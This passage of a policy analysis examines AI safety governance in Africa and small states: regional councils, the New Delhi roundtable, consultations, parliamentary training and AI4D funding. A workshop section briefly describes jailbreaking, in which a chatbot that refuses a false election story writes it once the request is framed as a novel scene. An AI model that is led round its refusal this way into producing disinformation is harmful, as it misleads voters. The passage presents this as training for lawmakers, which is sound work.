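Wiaterek and her co-authors expected the council to favour innovation over regulation, and so far they seem to have been right. The timetable weakens their argument that a regional body would be quicker than national ones. The council took 11 months from approval to its first in-person meeting, almost as long as the shorter national plans. Google and Microsoft, which sell AI in Africa, have seats on the council, so they would help decide whether to create a body that tests their products.

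### Would safety spending pay for itself?

Governments might spend more on safety if they thought it would help their economies grow. In a second Brookings article, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety work does this by preventing expensive accidents, making people willing to use new technology and reassuring foreign investors. They define safety broadly, to include everything from catastrophic misuse to biased software and lost jobs.

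A finance ministry would probably start with the cost of doing nothing. The article puts the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10 percent of GDP, or $4.12 billion. These figures cannot both be right, because Africa's combined GDP was about $2.7 trillion that year. Ten percent of that would be about $270 billion, and $4.12 billion is about 0.15 percent.

The Costa Rican example is better. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 government agencies there with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, and the article puts the damage at 2.4 percent of annual GDP. In a country with a GDP of $15 billion, a similar attack would cost $360 million. If such an attack had a one in 50 chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss would be $7.2 million. A $1 million programme would pay for itself if it cut that loss by about 14 percent.

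But the ministry would then have to decide how to spend the $1 million. Backups, software updates and staff training would probably do more against ransomware than an office that tests AI models. According to the paper, AI can make such attacks more frequent and severe. This makes basic defences more valuable, but it does not show that AI safety research is the best way to provide them.

The paper's other two examples come from older technologies, and a sceptical official could use both against its argument. The Philippines spent more than $2 billion on the Bataan nuclear plant, which never operated. The paper attributes this to a failure to consider local risks. However, the government abandoned the finished plant in 1986, shortly after the Chernobyl disaster, partly because of safety fears. The example supports checking for danger before building, but it also shows that safety concerns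 can stop a project after the money has been spent.

M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, is supposed to show that security builds trust and that trust brings customers. Its security surely helped, but Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile payments, so an official could equally cite M-PESA as a reason to regulate later. The authors also say that public trust in AI is already high in the Global Majority. If so, safety spending would add less trust, though it might prevent a scandal that destroys it. But the 2021 poll that Anthony and colleagues cite found that distrust was highest in lower-income countries.

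The ministry might also object that foreign developers make the models and earn most of the profits, so they should pay for the tests. If Malawi finds a dangerous fault in a model, every country that uses the model benefits, but Malawi bears the cost. This is a good argument for sharing the work across a region or having donors pay for it.

The case for testing an AI system before a government buys it is much stronger. Tanzania's trouble with road-repair software trained on foreign roads is a more relevant example than a nuclear plant. A ministry that tried such a tool on 200 photographs of its own roads could find the problem in a few days and refuse to pay until the supplier fixed it. A finance minister could approve that test without holding any particular view on catastrophic risk.

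## The New Delhi roundtable on safe AI for Africa

The people around CASA mostly gave African governments written advice. On 20 February 2026, three African groups instead held a discussion at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi about what safe AI would mean for Africa, and invited a Kenyan ambassador and several other experts. According to AI Safety South Africa's *Toward Collective Action*, the organisers were AI Safety South Africa, ILINA and the Tech Governance Project, and 31 people attended.

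The summit was the fourth in an international series on AI that began in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. The roundtable was a side event on the last evening and lasted about an hour.

### The questions and the panel

According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), a moderator opened by asking what safe and trusted AI means for Africa, what progress the continent has made and who made it, and which kinds of collaboration are most promising.

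The organisers had advertised a narrower discussion of neglected risks, including catastrophic and dual-use ones, and gave cyberattacks, biological threats and disinformation as examples. In the session, the moderators asked more open questions about which outcomes would be bad for Africa, what Africans want from AI, how countries could cooperate, and what governments should consider before putting AI into critical infrastructure. They never asked directly about progress, though some panellists talked about it.

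Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, was the only panellist who worked for an African government. Chinasa Okolo, who had co-written the Brookings advice to the Africa AI Council, now worked on AI policy at the United Nations. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician, directed the University of Cape Town's AI initiative. Mark Gaffley ran legal affairs and operations at the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank.

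A fifth guest, Kola Ijasan of the think tank Research ICT Africa, was due to take part but never spoke. He might have challenged the advertised agenda. After the summit, the think tank complained in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) that global safety discussions often focus on frontier risks and ignore immediate harms such as targeted hate and discrimination.

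### What Thigo meant by "existential"

Thigo began by saying that Africa is not homogeneous and that he was giving a Kenyan view. He worried that people who rely on AI instead of building their own abilities lose some of their agency. He also objected to companies that take African data and customers while the value accumulates abroad, which he called "digital neocolonialism".

His third danger was AI built without African knowledge, wisdom and cultures. He called this an existential threat and "almost a civilization extinction story". He later used "existential" for harms to society, especially threats to democracy and social harmony. He saw no chance of an AI "pressing a nuclear button in Africa", although he thought a few scientists should study AI systems that escape control.

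The nuclear example is a weak argument against worrying about catastrophic risk, because a catastrophe that starts elsewhere can still reach Kenya. Thigo was more convincing about his own government. He said that African countries had AI strategies but no real AI policies, and that his public-sector colleagues thought AI was just ChatGPT and were not even thinking about safety. He told the organisers that this shortage of talent made their work important, which is a fairly good argument for training people, whatever one thinks of the risks the syllabus covers.

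### Elections, exams and software that does not work

Shock's most urgent worry was a breakdown of trust. He said that false information was already spreading around elections in Ghana, South Africa and Nigeria, and that organised campaigns often targeted women in politics. As he acknowledged, the problem is older than AI, but one person can now build an AI agent to run such a campaign. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added to the problem so far.

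Someone in the audience asked whether the law should require watermarks on AI-generated media. Shock thought watermarks would help only briefly, because anyone planning a disinformation campaign would choose an openly released model that does not add them. Thigo hopes Africans will use open-source AI to build their own models, which would free Kenya from a foreign supplier, but the same openness would also help the disinformation campaigners Shock worries about.

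Okolo wanted better records of harm from AI. When she searched existing databases of AI incidents for "Africa", she got results about African Americans. She knew of universities in Nigeria and South Africa where AI had marked exams and students had struggled to challenge their scores, but such cases rarely made the news. Without records, an education ministry cannot tell whether it has two bad marking systems or 200. At a summit in Paris a year earlier, she had discussed an incident database with a researcher, apparently from ILINA.

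She also worried about what governments buy. In her work with the World Bank, she had found that suppliers were bombarding African governments with AI products, many of them unnecessary, and that officials often lacked the capacity to judge them. She said that building hospitals, paying teachers and fixing the electricity grid would often do more good and leave less room for waste.

Thigo agreed that governments should act when they buy. He said companies dislike audits but want the business, so governments should write audits and safety benchmarks into the contract. He also advised them to avoid relying on a single supplier and to consider local firms, which domestic courts can hold to account. He described no contract in which this had worked, and a small country might have to join other buyers to get such terms. This is one reason to take seriously his advice that African countries "stop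 competing" with each other.

Shock gave examples of cooperation, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, which teaches machine learning. He also said his university had announced an African Compute Initiative that day, to let researchers elsewhere on the continent use its computers.

Gaffley advised governments to ask whether they needed AI at all and to keep offline services for people who could not use it. One audience member said that 64 percent of Africans had no internet access. Another thanked the moderators for taking a spoken question, since not everyone could submit questions by QR code.

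Thigo did not want governments to avoid AI. He said Kenya and the World Bank had used it to find mistakes in the country's plans for extending its electricity network. He would rather governments bought AI for work like that than for chatbots.

### What South Africans know about AI

Gaffley told the panel that nearly 75 percent of South Africans in a national survey knew very little about AI. The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) gives the figure as 73 percent, made up of 37 percent who had never heard of AI and 36 percent who had heard of it but knew very little.

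The evidence for this is good. Trained fieldworkers from the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African research body, interviewed more than 3,000 people over 16 in towns and rural areas across all nine provinces, using each person's preferred official language. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI questions as part of the nationally representative South African Social Attitudes Survey for 2024/25. Gaffley's own think tank designed the questions, with funding from the Canadian and British governments.

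He drew a weaker conclusion from it, that Africans may be some way from being able to define what they want from AI. A survey of South Africa cannot show this for Nigeria or Chad. People can also say what they want from AI, such as having a nurse check its advice, without knowing what a language model is. Even in South Africa, respondents hoped AI would improve health and create jobs, and feared it would replace workers or help scammers. They wanted limits on AI that provides care without supervision.

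The survey respondents were less concerned about AI taking over than about how to use it or get access to it. Their concerns were closer to what the panel said than to the advertised agenda. The survey reached a far wider range of people than a panel of four experts could represent, but it could not provide detailed policy guidance, such as how a ministry should write an audit clause.

### Where the organisers and the panel agreed

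The organisers and their guests agreed most about institutions. Thigo said that African scientists needed access to AI models to test them, so that governments could hold AI companies responsible for harm. Okolo called for AI safety institutes that could evaluate products independently. AI Safety South Africa already does this kind of testing, and Abungu and Okolo had proposed a regional body for it in 2025.

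Such an institute could work on both groups' concerns, with the same staff testing for everyday faults and dangerous answers. Testing whether an AI system would help with biological weapons would be harder, because it needs specialists and strict security.

But the panel showed little interest in the more catastrophic part of the agenda. Of the three threats the organisers had advertised (disinformation, biological threats and cyberattacks), only disinformation came up in the transcript. Shock called the danger of AI getting out of control "extremely important to study", then returned to problems that exist now.

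The panel cared more about who owns AI, who profits from it and whether governments should buy it at all. Safety testing does little to address these questions. A model could pass every test and still leave Kenya paying a foreign company for a service that its own officials no longer know how to provide.

Okolo wanted safety institutes partly so that governments would not have to rely on foreign organisations, including philanthropic ones, whose solutions might not fit African needs. Foreign philanthropy pays for much of the work of ILINA and AI Safety South Africa, which organised the session, but nobody there mentioned this.

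### Was it a good consultation?

A good consultation lets the people affected help choose the questions. It takes place before the decision is made, and someone has a duty to respond to what participants say. Afterwards, the organisers publish what they heard and what they changed because of it.

The organisers chose the questions and the guests in New Delhi, and the panellists had probably seen a plan in advance, since Okolo referred to a draft. But the organisers did not control the answers. The questions were open enough for Thigo to reject the usual meaning of "existential risk", and the moderators did not try to bring him back to it.

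The guest list was narrower. The organisers already knew at least two of the four panellists, since Okolo had written with Abungu, and Shock's university had hosted AI Safety South Africa's fellowship. None of the four was there as a student with a disputed exam mark or an official who had bought a useless system, so the session consulted informed observers more than people AI had harmed. This is normal for a small expert panel.

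The roundtable's timing was a bigger problem. The organisers said they hoped to contribute to the summit's wider outcomes, but governments had almost certainly settled the main one, the declaration, by then. A revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is dated 19 February, the day before the roundtable. The declaration was also voluntary, so changes to its text would not have bound anyone.

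Other Africans had little influence on it either. Nalwoga reports in *India AI Impact Summit* that only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration, which suggested to her that the hosts had consulted Africans too little or chosen an agenda that did not suit them. She also says that African civil society and academics were largely on the sidelines. The roundtable did at least give a few of them an hour to speak.

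Nobody at the session had to act on what they heard. Thigo made one specific request, that the organisers consider writing guidebooks and negotiation tools for officials who deal with AI companies. A moderator closed by inviting everyone to a social at a nearby café that evening. The event page for the social, AI Safety South Africa's *Chai & Connect*, lists six attendees.

The organisers had collected contact details and feedback, so they may have followed up privately. But they announced no report, second meeting or reply to Thigo. They could have easily fixed much of this by publishing a page that listed each request and who would take it on, or why nobody would.

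The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups at the same summit, came closer to a proper consultation. Its meetings began in Oslo in June 2025 and continued in Cape Town and Barcelona that November. It also contributed to two of the summit's official expert groups. After the summit, it published recommendations, held a debriefing and planned a session with the Swiss government, which will host the next summit.

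The coalition's New Delhi meeting on 17 February included officials from Kenya and South Africa and staff from Anthropic and Google, according to CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi*. The coalition says its work helped shape voluntary industry commitments on multilingual AI, but this is its own account. It also had far more resources than the roundtable, since it and an Indian university centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders to Delhi. Still, starting eight months early costs less than flying in 50 people, and it gave the roundtable's participants a chance to comment before the hosts had finished deciding.

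### A donor beside the ministers

On the same evening as the roundtable, AI Safety Connect, a better-connected group, held a session on international coordination. The group organises meetings on frontier AI safety at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. Its panel, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), had no African officials. The panellists included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the head of the OECD, a vice president of the World Bank and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor.

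Tallinn said his worries differed from the other panellists'. He was much less concerned about how people use AI than about the leading companies' "cutthroat race" to build systems smarter than themselves. He wanted the companies to slow down and tell the public more about what they know. He thought the United States was reluctant to interfere because it relied on AI for economic power, while the rest of the world did not understand the danger. He thought other countries could force a change if they understood it, since together they have more people and economic power than the United States.

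Thigo and Tallinn therefore wanted nearly opposite things from African governments. Tallinn hoped countries outside the race would learn to fear it and press for a slowdown, while Thigo thought they should leave such fears to a few scientists and deal with the harms they could already see.

In their examples, the ministers were closer to Thigo. Malaysia's minister, Gobind Singh Deo, talked about online scams, deepfakes and risks to children and older people. He also warned that rules would be strong only "on paper" without an agency to enforce them. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI policy to deciding how far apart aircraft should take off, which takes years of research and testing. She wanted better testing tools within 12 months.

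Both discussions covered testing and the recording of incidents. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called transparency and incident reporting the most important thing to build and thought it might grow into an international response centre. A centre that relied on the databases Okolo had searched would miss most AI incidents in Nigeria.

The session was also much closer to its donors. AI Safety Connect's founder thanked the sponsors from the stage, including the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and an investment firm run by the moderator. AI Safety Connect also lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which had helped pay for the Cape Town fellowship, as a supporter. The organisers were open about these ties, and Tallinn has relevant experience as an early investor in AI companies. But a donor seated beside two ministers has a chance to influence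 governments, and most African groups do not have that chance.

Access to ministers did not get these concerns into the declaration. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, complained in BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit* that many risks discussed urgently in the corridors, including loss of control, "didn't make it to the official outcome". AI Safety Connect, which meets every six months, had already planned to gather again at the UN General Assembly.

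### A small state as co-host

Nine months later, Barbados had more control over the agenda when it and the United Nations hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, its capital, on 23 November 2026. Barbados is fairly rich for the Caribbean, but it has fewer than 300,000 people and builds no frontier models. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

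The summit covered both sides of the New Delhi argument. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that, according to Finland's government, the summit responded to a call by Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. The organisers also planned a roundtable on access, inclusion and languages. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted every country to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions, much as Okolo had.

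Mottley also agreed with Thigo about using the purchase as leverage. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale. She thought a company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

A contract could give the government the right to stop using a model, but it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack the bank. If the hospitals depended on that model, cutting it off would cause its own emergency unless they had kept an alternative, as Gaffley advised.

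The Bridgetown summit, like the New Delhi meeting, was not binding. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said beforehand that Guterres's proposed framework for managing AI risks was neither a treaty nor a regulation, and the organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). As an example of the gap to be closed, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

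People can check later whether the summit's requests were met. Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year and to set up independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, and that the summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

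## Answering government consultations and training officials

The New Delhi roundtable came too late to affect the summit's declaration. A group that answers a public consultation can comment while a government is still drafting, without an invitation or a plane ticket. It also avoids some of the risk that Araujo saw in early meetings with officials, because a civil servant can easily ignore a poor comment.

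Heramb Podar, an Indian policy researcher, thinks more people should answer government consultations. He has helped draft recommendations for Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia, Israel and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Some of the consultations he and his colleagues answered drew fewer than ten submissions. With so few, he argues, one good comment can change how a ministry sees a risk or correct a basic mistake. One policy document, for example, contained the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

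Podar also sees national rules as a fallback in case stronger foreign ones disappear, as an American executive order on AI already has. In many of these countries the state is more powerful than any company, so he wants safeguards on how police forces and welfare ministries use AI. Those safeguards would be useful even to officials who don't think about catastrophic risks.

### Few comments and few replies

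Consultations in rich countries often draw few comments too. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The figure for India below comes from Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI governance guidelines development completed*.

| Country | Comments received | People per comment, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 510 | 52,000 |
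| Colombia | 73 | 720,000 |
| United States | 326 | 1 million |
| India | Over 100 | Up to 14 million |

Lesotho has about 2.3 million people, so even nine comments there would be one for every 260,000 people, a higher rate than in the United States. The small number of comments still supports Podar's argument, because an official can read all nine in an afternoon.

But the official also has to act on the comments. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials in any of the three countries had responded to what people told them. If that is typical, a good comment may have no more effect in a consultation with few responses than in one with many.

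A government can also withdraw a draft policy during the consultation, after some people may have already responded. South Africa published a draft AI policy on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. The minister withdrew it after 16 days in a statement about the draft's integrity, according to Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026).

Britain's experience gives some reason to be patient. Researchers on catastrophic risk sent written evidence to parliamentary committees in 2016 and 2017, years before the government took up the subject. Some people in effective altruism think this helped make the subject respectable. They may be right, but Britain also had those researchers at its leading universities, where officials could call them.

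### Lesotho's policy from draft to publication

Lesotho's AI policy is the easiest to follow because several of its stages have dates. On 20 March 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in Washington sent the government comments on the second draft. Podar has been a research fellow at CAIDP and wrote statements for international consultations, according to The Org's *Heramb Podar*. The comments are therefore probably the Lesotho work he describes, though CAIDP's list of submissions doesn't include authors' names.

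The comments may have come late. Lesotho's technology minister, Nthati Moorosi, had already presented the policy to other African ministers on 3 March as newly developed and validated, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho's AI Vision Takes Center Stage at Ministerial Round Table* (2025). Validation usually means stakeholders have met and endorsed a draft. A ministry can still fix errors after that, but it is unlikely to redesign the policy.

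CAIDP usually asks countries to join the Council of Europe treaty, ban facial surveillance and require impact assessments of AI systems, and it probably asked Lesotho for something similar.

The text of the finished policy provides for an independent AI regulator, an advisory committee with members from several sectors, audits, and safety protocols for high-risk systems, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan* (2026). To credit CAIDP with any of these safeguards, someone would have to show that the second draft lacked it, and even that might not be enough. Podar says governments often copy or lightly adapt the Council of Europe treaty or UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. CAIDP draws on the same two documents, so the ministry could have arrived at the same wording without reading CAIDP's comments. In their accounts, neither the government nor the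 OECD attributes any change to an outside comment.

Moorosi signed the policy at a ceremony in Maseru, as Motsoeneng reports in *Lesotho takes major step in digital transformation*. The government published it on 17 August 2026, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* (2026). That day, the government also began a five-day workshop with the United Nations on a national strategy for carrying out the policy. The strategy will probably determine whether the regulator gets a budget, so a group that works only on the policy will miss the most important stage.

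The ministry also met with more than 100 stakeholders in person to validate three national documents, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lesotho accelerate AI roadmap*. A consultation that receives almost no written comments can therefore still involve many people, and a foreign group that counts only written comments will overestimate how much its own stands out.

The influence of CAIDP's comment to India is even harder to trace. CAIDP submitted it on 28 February 2025, and it was one of more than 100 comments. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the ministry set up a new committee in July to develop the framework, drawing on existing laws and developments abroad. The new committee's work would replace the report CAIDP had commented on.

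### What the Encode report asked for

Podar, Baffour and colleagues wrote *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* for the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The paper instead makes requests to rich governments. The 11 authors belong to Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI. Nine were in its groups in India, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan, and two were in the United States.

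The first of the five objectives was to set up AI safety institutes in the Global South. Rich countries would be asked to start a feasibility study within six months and help with the groundwork within two years. Existing institutes would offer fellowships, send experts in an emergency and share safety reports with governments before companies released their systems. The other objectives were a moratorium on autonomous weapons, safety audits for AI projects funded by aid agencies, human rights assessments, and tests for language and cultural bias. The list did not include loss of control over AI.

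They warned that companies would move risky work to countries with weak rules. Firms did something similar in the 1980s and 1990s when they shipped toxic waste from rich countries to poor ones, which led to an international treaty, the Basel Convention. The comparison works well for a company that wants to test unreliable medical software on patients who cannot sue, but less well for one training frontier models, because few of these countries have the necessary data centres.

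Probably the most practical of their ideas was a smaller one, that after each summit the organisers ask governments that had not attended to comment on the results and suggest topics for the next one. This would cost little, and it could have helped after New Delhi, where only 11 African countries endorsed the declaration. The larger requests had deadlines, but most were not assigned to a particular government, which makes them easy to ignore.

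### Who speaks for a country?

When few people answer a consultation, busy officials may mistake the priorities of a small foreign group for public opinion. If a ministry gets eight comments and three come from charities in Washington and London, foreigners have written more than a third of them. The charities may also have paid staff to write their comments, while a nurses' union has to rely on its members' spare time.

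One reply from Podar's side is that the authors are often nationals of the countries concerned. This is true of most of the Encode authors, but it depends on the consultation. Podar can write to the Indian government as an Indian, but he is a foreigner in Lesotho, where none of the Encode authors was based. Being a national also does not make someone representative. For example, a law graduate in Nairobi may know little about what Kenyan content moderators want.

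The other reply is that companies lobby anyway. In Colombia, Aaronson and Moreno counted 18 responses from the private sector and three from civil society organisations. Keeping foreign charities out would not help the nurses' union, and it could leave the companies with less opposition. But 42 of the 73 responses came from academics, so Colombia was already hearing from people outside the companies. Officials also know roughly what a cloud company wants, but the aims of a research centre with a neutral name may be much less obvious.

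No available evidence shows that an EA funder supported the Lesotho submission or the Encode report, so it would be unfair to call either one EA-funded lobbying. Podar does have personal ties to EA circles, including roles at the Future Impact Group and ERA Cambridge, which run research fellowships. A ministry might reasonably want to know about those ties, just as it would want to know that a professor had consulted for Google.

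Half a page of disclosure would deal with most of this. A submission could name its authors, the countries they live in and whoever paid for their time. It could also list the other governments that received similar text and any local groups that had read and supported it. *Comments and Input*, by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is a good model for listing local groups. It responds to the African Commission's draft study on AI and human rights, probably the same consultation that Podar answered, and names the African digital rights groups that contributed.

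Governments could publish every comment and explain what they did with it. CAIDP asks for this in *Public Voice*, which says agencies should give a "reasoned response" to a comment even if they disagree with it. With nine comments, an official could write a line on each main request in a day. Critics could then see how much influence foreign groups had, and Podar could find out whether his comments had any effect.

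### A morning with parliamentarians

In a statement for UN talks on AI in July 2026, the Government of Lesotho put capacity-building first among its four priorities. It argued that a country without skills and institutions cannot regulate AI or negotiate global rules from an informed position. Training officials addresses that problem more directly than sending them comments on consultations.

AI Safety Asia, an AI policy group, designed a workshop for members of parliament and their staff, with three and a quarter hours of teaching and group work. Participants first learn how data, algorithms and computing power drive progress in AI, and pick up enough technical vocabulary to follow a discussion of language models. They finish by comparing foreign and regional rules and working out what might suit their own country.

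In between, they try "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that a model ignores its own safety rules. A member might ask a chatbot for a false story about an election, get a refusal, and then get the story by calling it a scene from a novel. Someone who has done this is less likely to accept a supplier's promise that its product cannot produce disinformation. Members will probably remember this part, but it may also lead them to overestimate the danger, since a model that writes a fake news story will not necessarily help anyone build a weapon.

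The workshop's broad aims cover access to AI tools, good data management, long-term investment in skills, bias and national security. Thigo could have agreed with most of these. Parliamentarians are also a sensible audience, because they vote on laws and can question ministers about what the government buys.

The programme has no test before or after the session, and it does not give the number of participants. Three hours is enough to teach participants a few good questions, but not how to draft a law. The organisers could measure learning by giving participants a one-page contract for an AI system at the start and a different one at the end, and asking each time what is missing. A member who missed the lack of an audit clause at 9:30 but spotted the same omission at 13:00 would have learned something useful. Six months later, the organisers could check whether any participant had asked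 about AI in parliament.

There is no proof that an EA funder paid for this workshop. Its subject and the group's name resemble those of EA-funded projects, but that is not evidence of who paid.

### Diplomats in Geneva

Funding for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with diplomats in Geneva, is clearer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $400,000 for the institute, more than it recommended for either ILINA or CASA in 2025.

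Geneva is an efficient place to reach many low-resource countries because most of them keep a diplomatic mission there. A small mission may have two or three diplomats who cover health, trade and human rights as well as AI. They have little time to study a draft text, so a briefing the week before a negotiation could help them more than a long course.

The drawback of training diplomats is that they usually change posts after a few years. Someone who learns about AI in Geneva may spend the next posting on fisheries in Brussels. Their government keeps the benefit only if they leave good notes or train a successor. Diplomats also depend on instructions from their capital, so if Lesotho's ministry has no view on testing frontier models, its delegate may understand the issue well but have no position to present.

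Training diplomats is the most direct way for a donor worried about catastrophe to influence votes and texts at the UN. If a delegation proposed new wording after the training, its diplomat's account of where the idea came from would help show whether the training had mattered.

### A six-country study that needs a funder

The Centre for African AI Risk and Governance (CAIRN) wants to find out what African governments need before it trains or advises them. Its founder, Alex Hakuzimana, is a doctor and health economist who advises the Gambian health ministry. In 2026 he asked donors on Manifund for $27,800 to study how ready public bodies are to govern AI in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Rwanda, Ghana and the Gambia. He also planned to hold at least one roundtable with ministry officials, civil society and technical experts.

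The request covers six months of Hakuzimana's living costs at $4,000 a month, $1,800 for internet access and an AI research tool, and $2,000 to attend an effective altruism conference in New York. It would not pay for the study itself. By December 2026 he expected to have designed the interviews and written a scoping memo. He would then need another $100,000 to $250,000 for a pilot project.

Hakuzimana has government experience that most young AI safety groups lack. He has advised ministers in several African countries and helped design national-scale health programmes, so officials may well answer his calls. He has much less training in AI governance, mostly from recent courses. He also described CAIRN as Africa's first institution focused mainly on frontier AI risk, which overlooks ILINA and AI Safety South Africa.

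The budget has a line for a trip to New York, but none for any other trip or for the roundtable. This makes sense for someone who needs donors, since most of them are in America, but it means that a project to learn what six African governments need would spend its travel money on meeting funders.

CAIRN had raised no outside money when it applied, and Hakuzimana had paid for his AI governance training and early work on the project with family savings. In June 2026 the request was still collecting pledges, which Manifund returns if a project misses its minimum. It is not clear whether he got the money. He predicted that without it he would take a job and put off building the institution for two or three years.

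## The development-agency route: AI safety work funded by Canada and Britain

While Hakuzimana was asking private donors for $27,800, two governments were already funding AI research in Africa on a much larger scale. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) run the Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) programme. FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), puts the programme's budget at £63.6 million (about $85 million) for the five years to March 2029. Britain provides £53 million of that.

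AI4D promotes "responsible AI", which IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines as AI that is safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable. The programme did not grow out of effective altruism or a fear of catastrophe, but since 2025 it has also paid for an AI safety centre in Cape Town, so it offers a fair comparison with the EA-funded groups.

### Laboratories at public universities

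IDRC and Sweden's aid agency started AI4D in 2020 with CAD20 million for five years. The first phase supported three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local AI projects. Britain joined in November 2023, at the first AI safety summit, with an agreement worth £38 million, according to AI4D's *About* page. In June 2024 Canada and Britain extended the programme to poorer countries in Asia and the Pacific.

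AI4D differs most from the EA route in its laboratories. In a 2021 call, it offered each laboratory CAD1 million, or roughly $700,000, over three years. Only public universities in low- and lower-middle-income African countries could apply. These universities already have a payroll, lecturers and new students every year, and they can keep teaching a course after the grant ends. But the rule meant that a small, new charity like ILINA could not have applied, however good its work.

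Later grants last about as long. IDRC's *African Growth and AI Network* lists CAD1.7 million over four years for the University of Cape Town to study how AI affects jobs and inequality. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* lists CAD8.4 million over three years to give African researchers more computing power.

The FCDO review counts 12 laboratories in 11 countries by April 2025, but it describes those in Nigeria and Ethiopia as "soon to be established", so at most ten were running.

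Most of what AI4D supports has little to do with AI safety as EA donors understand it. A team at Kwame Nkrumah University in Ghana trained a model to identify mosquito species from the sound of their wings. The University of Embu in Kenya built a chatbot that uses local slang to talk to young people about HIV testing. The review does not separate spending on safety from spending on projects like these.

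### How AI4D marks its own work

The FCDO's own programme staff led the review and gave AI4D an A+, which means it did better than expected. Some of the results matched their targets exactly. Grantees had 22 meetings with senior policymakers, informed 11 policies and trained 85 people in inclusion, while AI4D reached 1,100 beneficiaries and its projects raised £950,000 from others. The programme most likely set some of these targets when it already knew the results. The review does describe the beneficiary and fundraising figures as baselines for later years.

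AI4D's influence on policy seems more substantial. According to the review, its grantees contributed to the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and to the African Union's continental strategy. No EA-funded group in Africa has shown comparable access to governments. But the review does not identify any passage that a grantee wrote or changed, so this influence is as hard to measure as the comments on Lesotho's policy were to trace.

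AI4D's main measure of long-term success will be the number of African and Asian countries that improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the index with money from IDRC and the FCDO, which also fund AI4D.

The index gives countries credit for work by universities and charities as well as by governments, and AI4D funds universities and charities. A country's score could therefore rise because AI4D opened a laboratory there, even if its government did nothing. The agencies could fix most of this problem by excluding their own grantees' work when they use the index to judge the programme.

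IDRC did pay a consultancy, Genesis Analytics, to evaluate the first phase. Neither Condor Camp nor ILINA seems to have had an outside evaluation.

### The hub in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025, as Julius reported in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). Its leaders are Jonathan Shock, the mathematician who spoke at the New Delhi roundtable, and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's chief executive. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the network's first laboratory dedicated to policy and governance.

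IDRC's announcement gives no budget for the hub. If the grant resembles AI4D's other university grants, it is probably worth CAD1 million to CAD2 million ($700,000 to $1.4 million) over three or four years. That would be only one to two times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for ILINA and CASA in a single round. The agencies spend far more than EA donors on AI in Africa, but perhaps not much more on AI safety there.

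The hub's plans centre on teaching. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* lists two courses at honours level, which in South Africa is an extra year after a first degree. One is an interdisciplinary course on AI safety, peace and security in Africa, and the other is a technical course in the mathematics department. The hub plans to offer places to 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student.

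It also plans red-teaming workshops, in which people attack an AI system to find its faults, and a course in "AI diplomacy" for African policymakers. It would hold quarterly hackathons and offer free online courses to other AI4D laboratories. The British government's announcement, FCDO (2025), also lists tools for detecting AI risks in several African languages.

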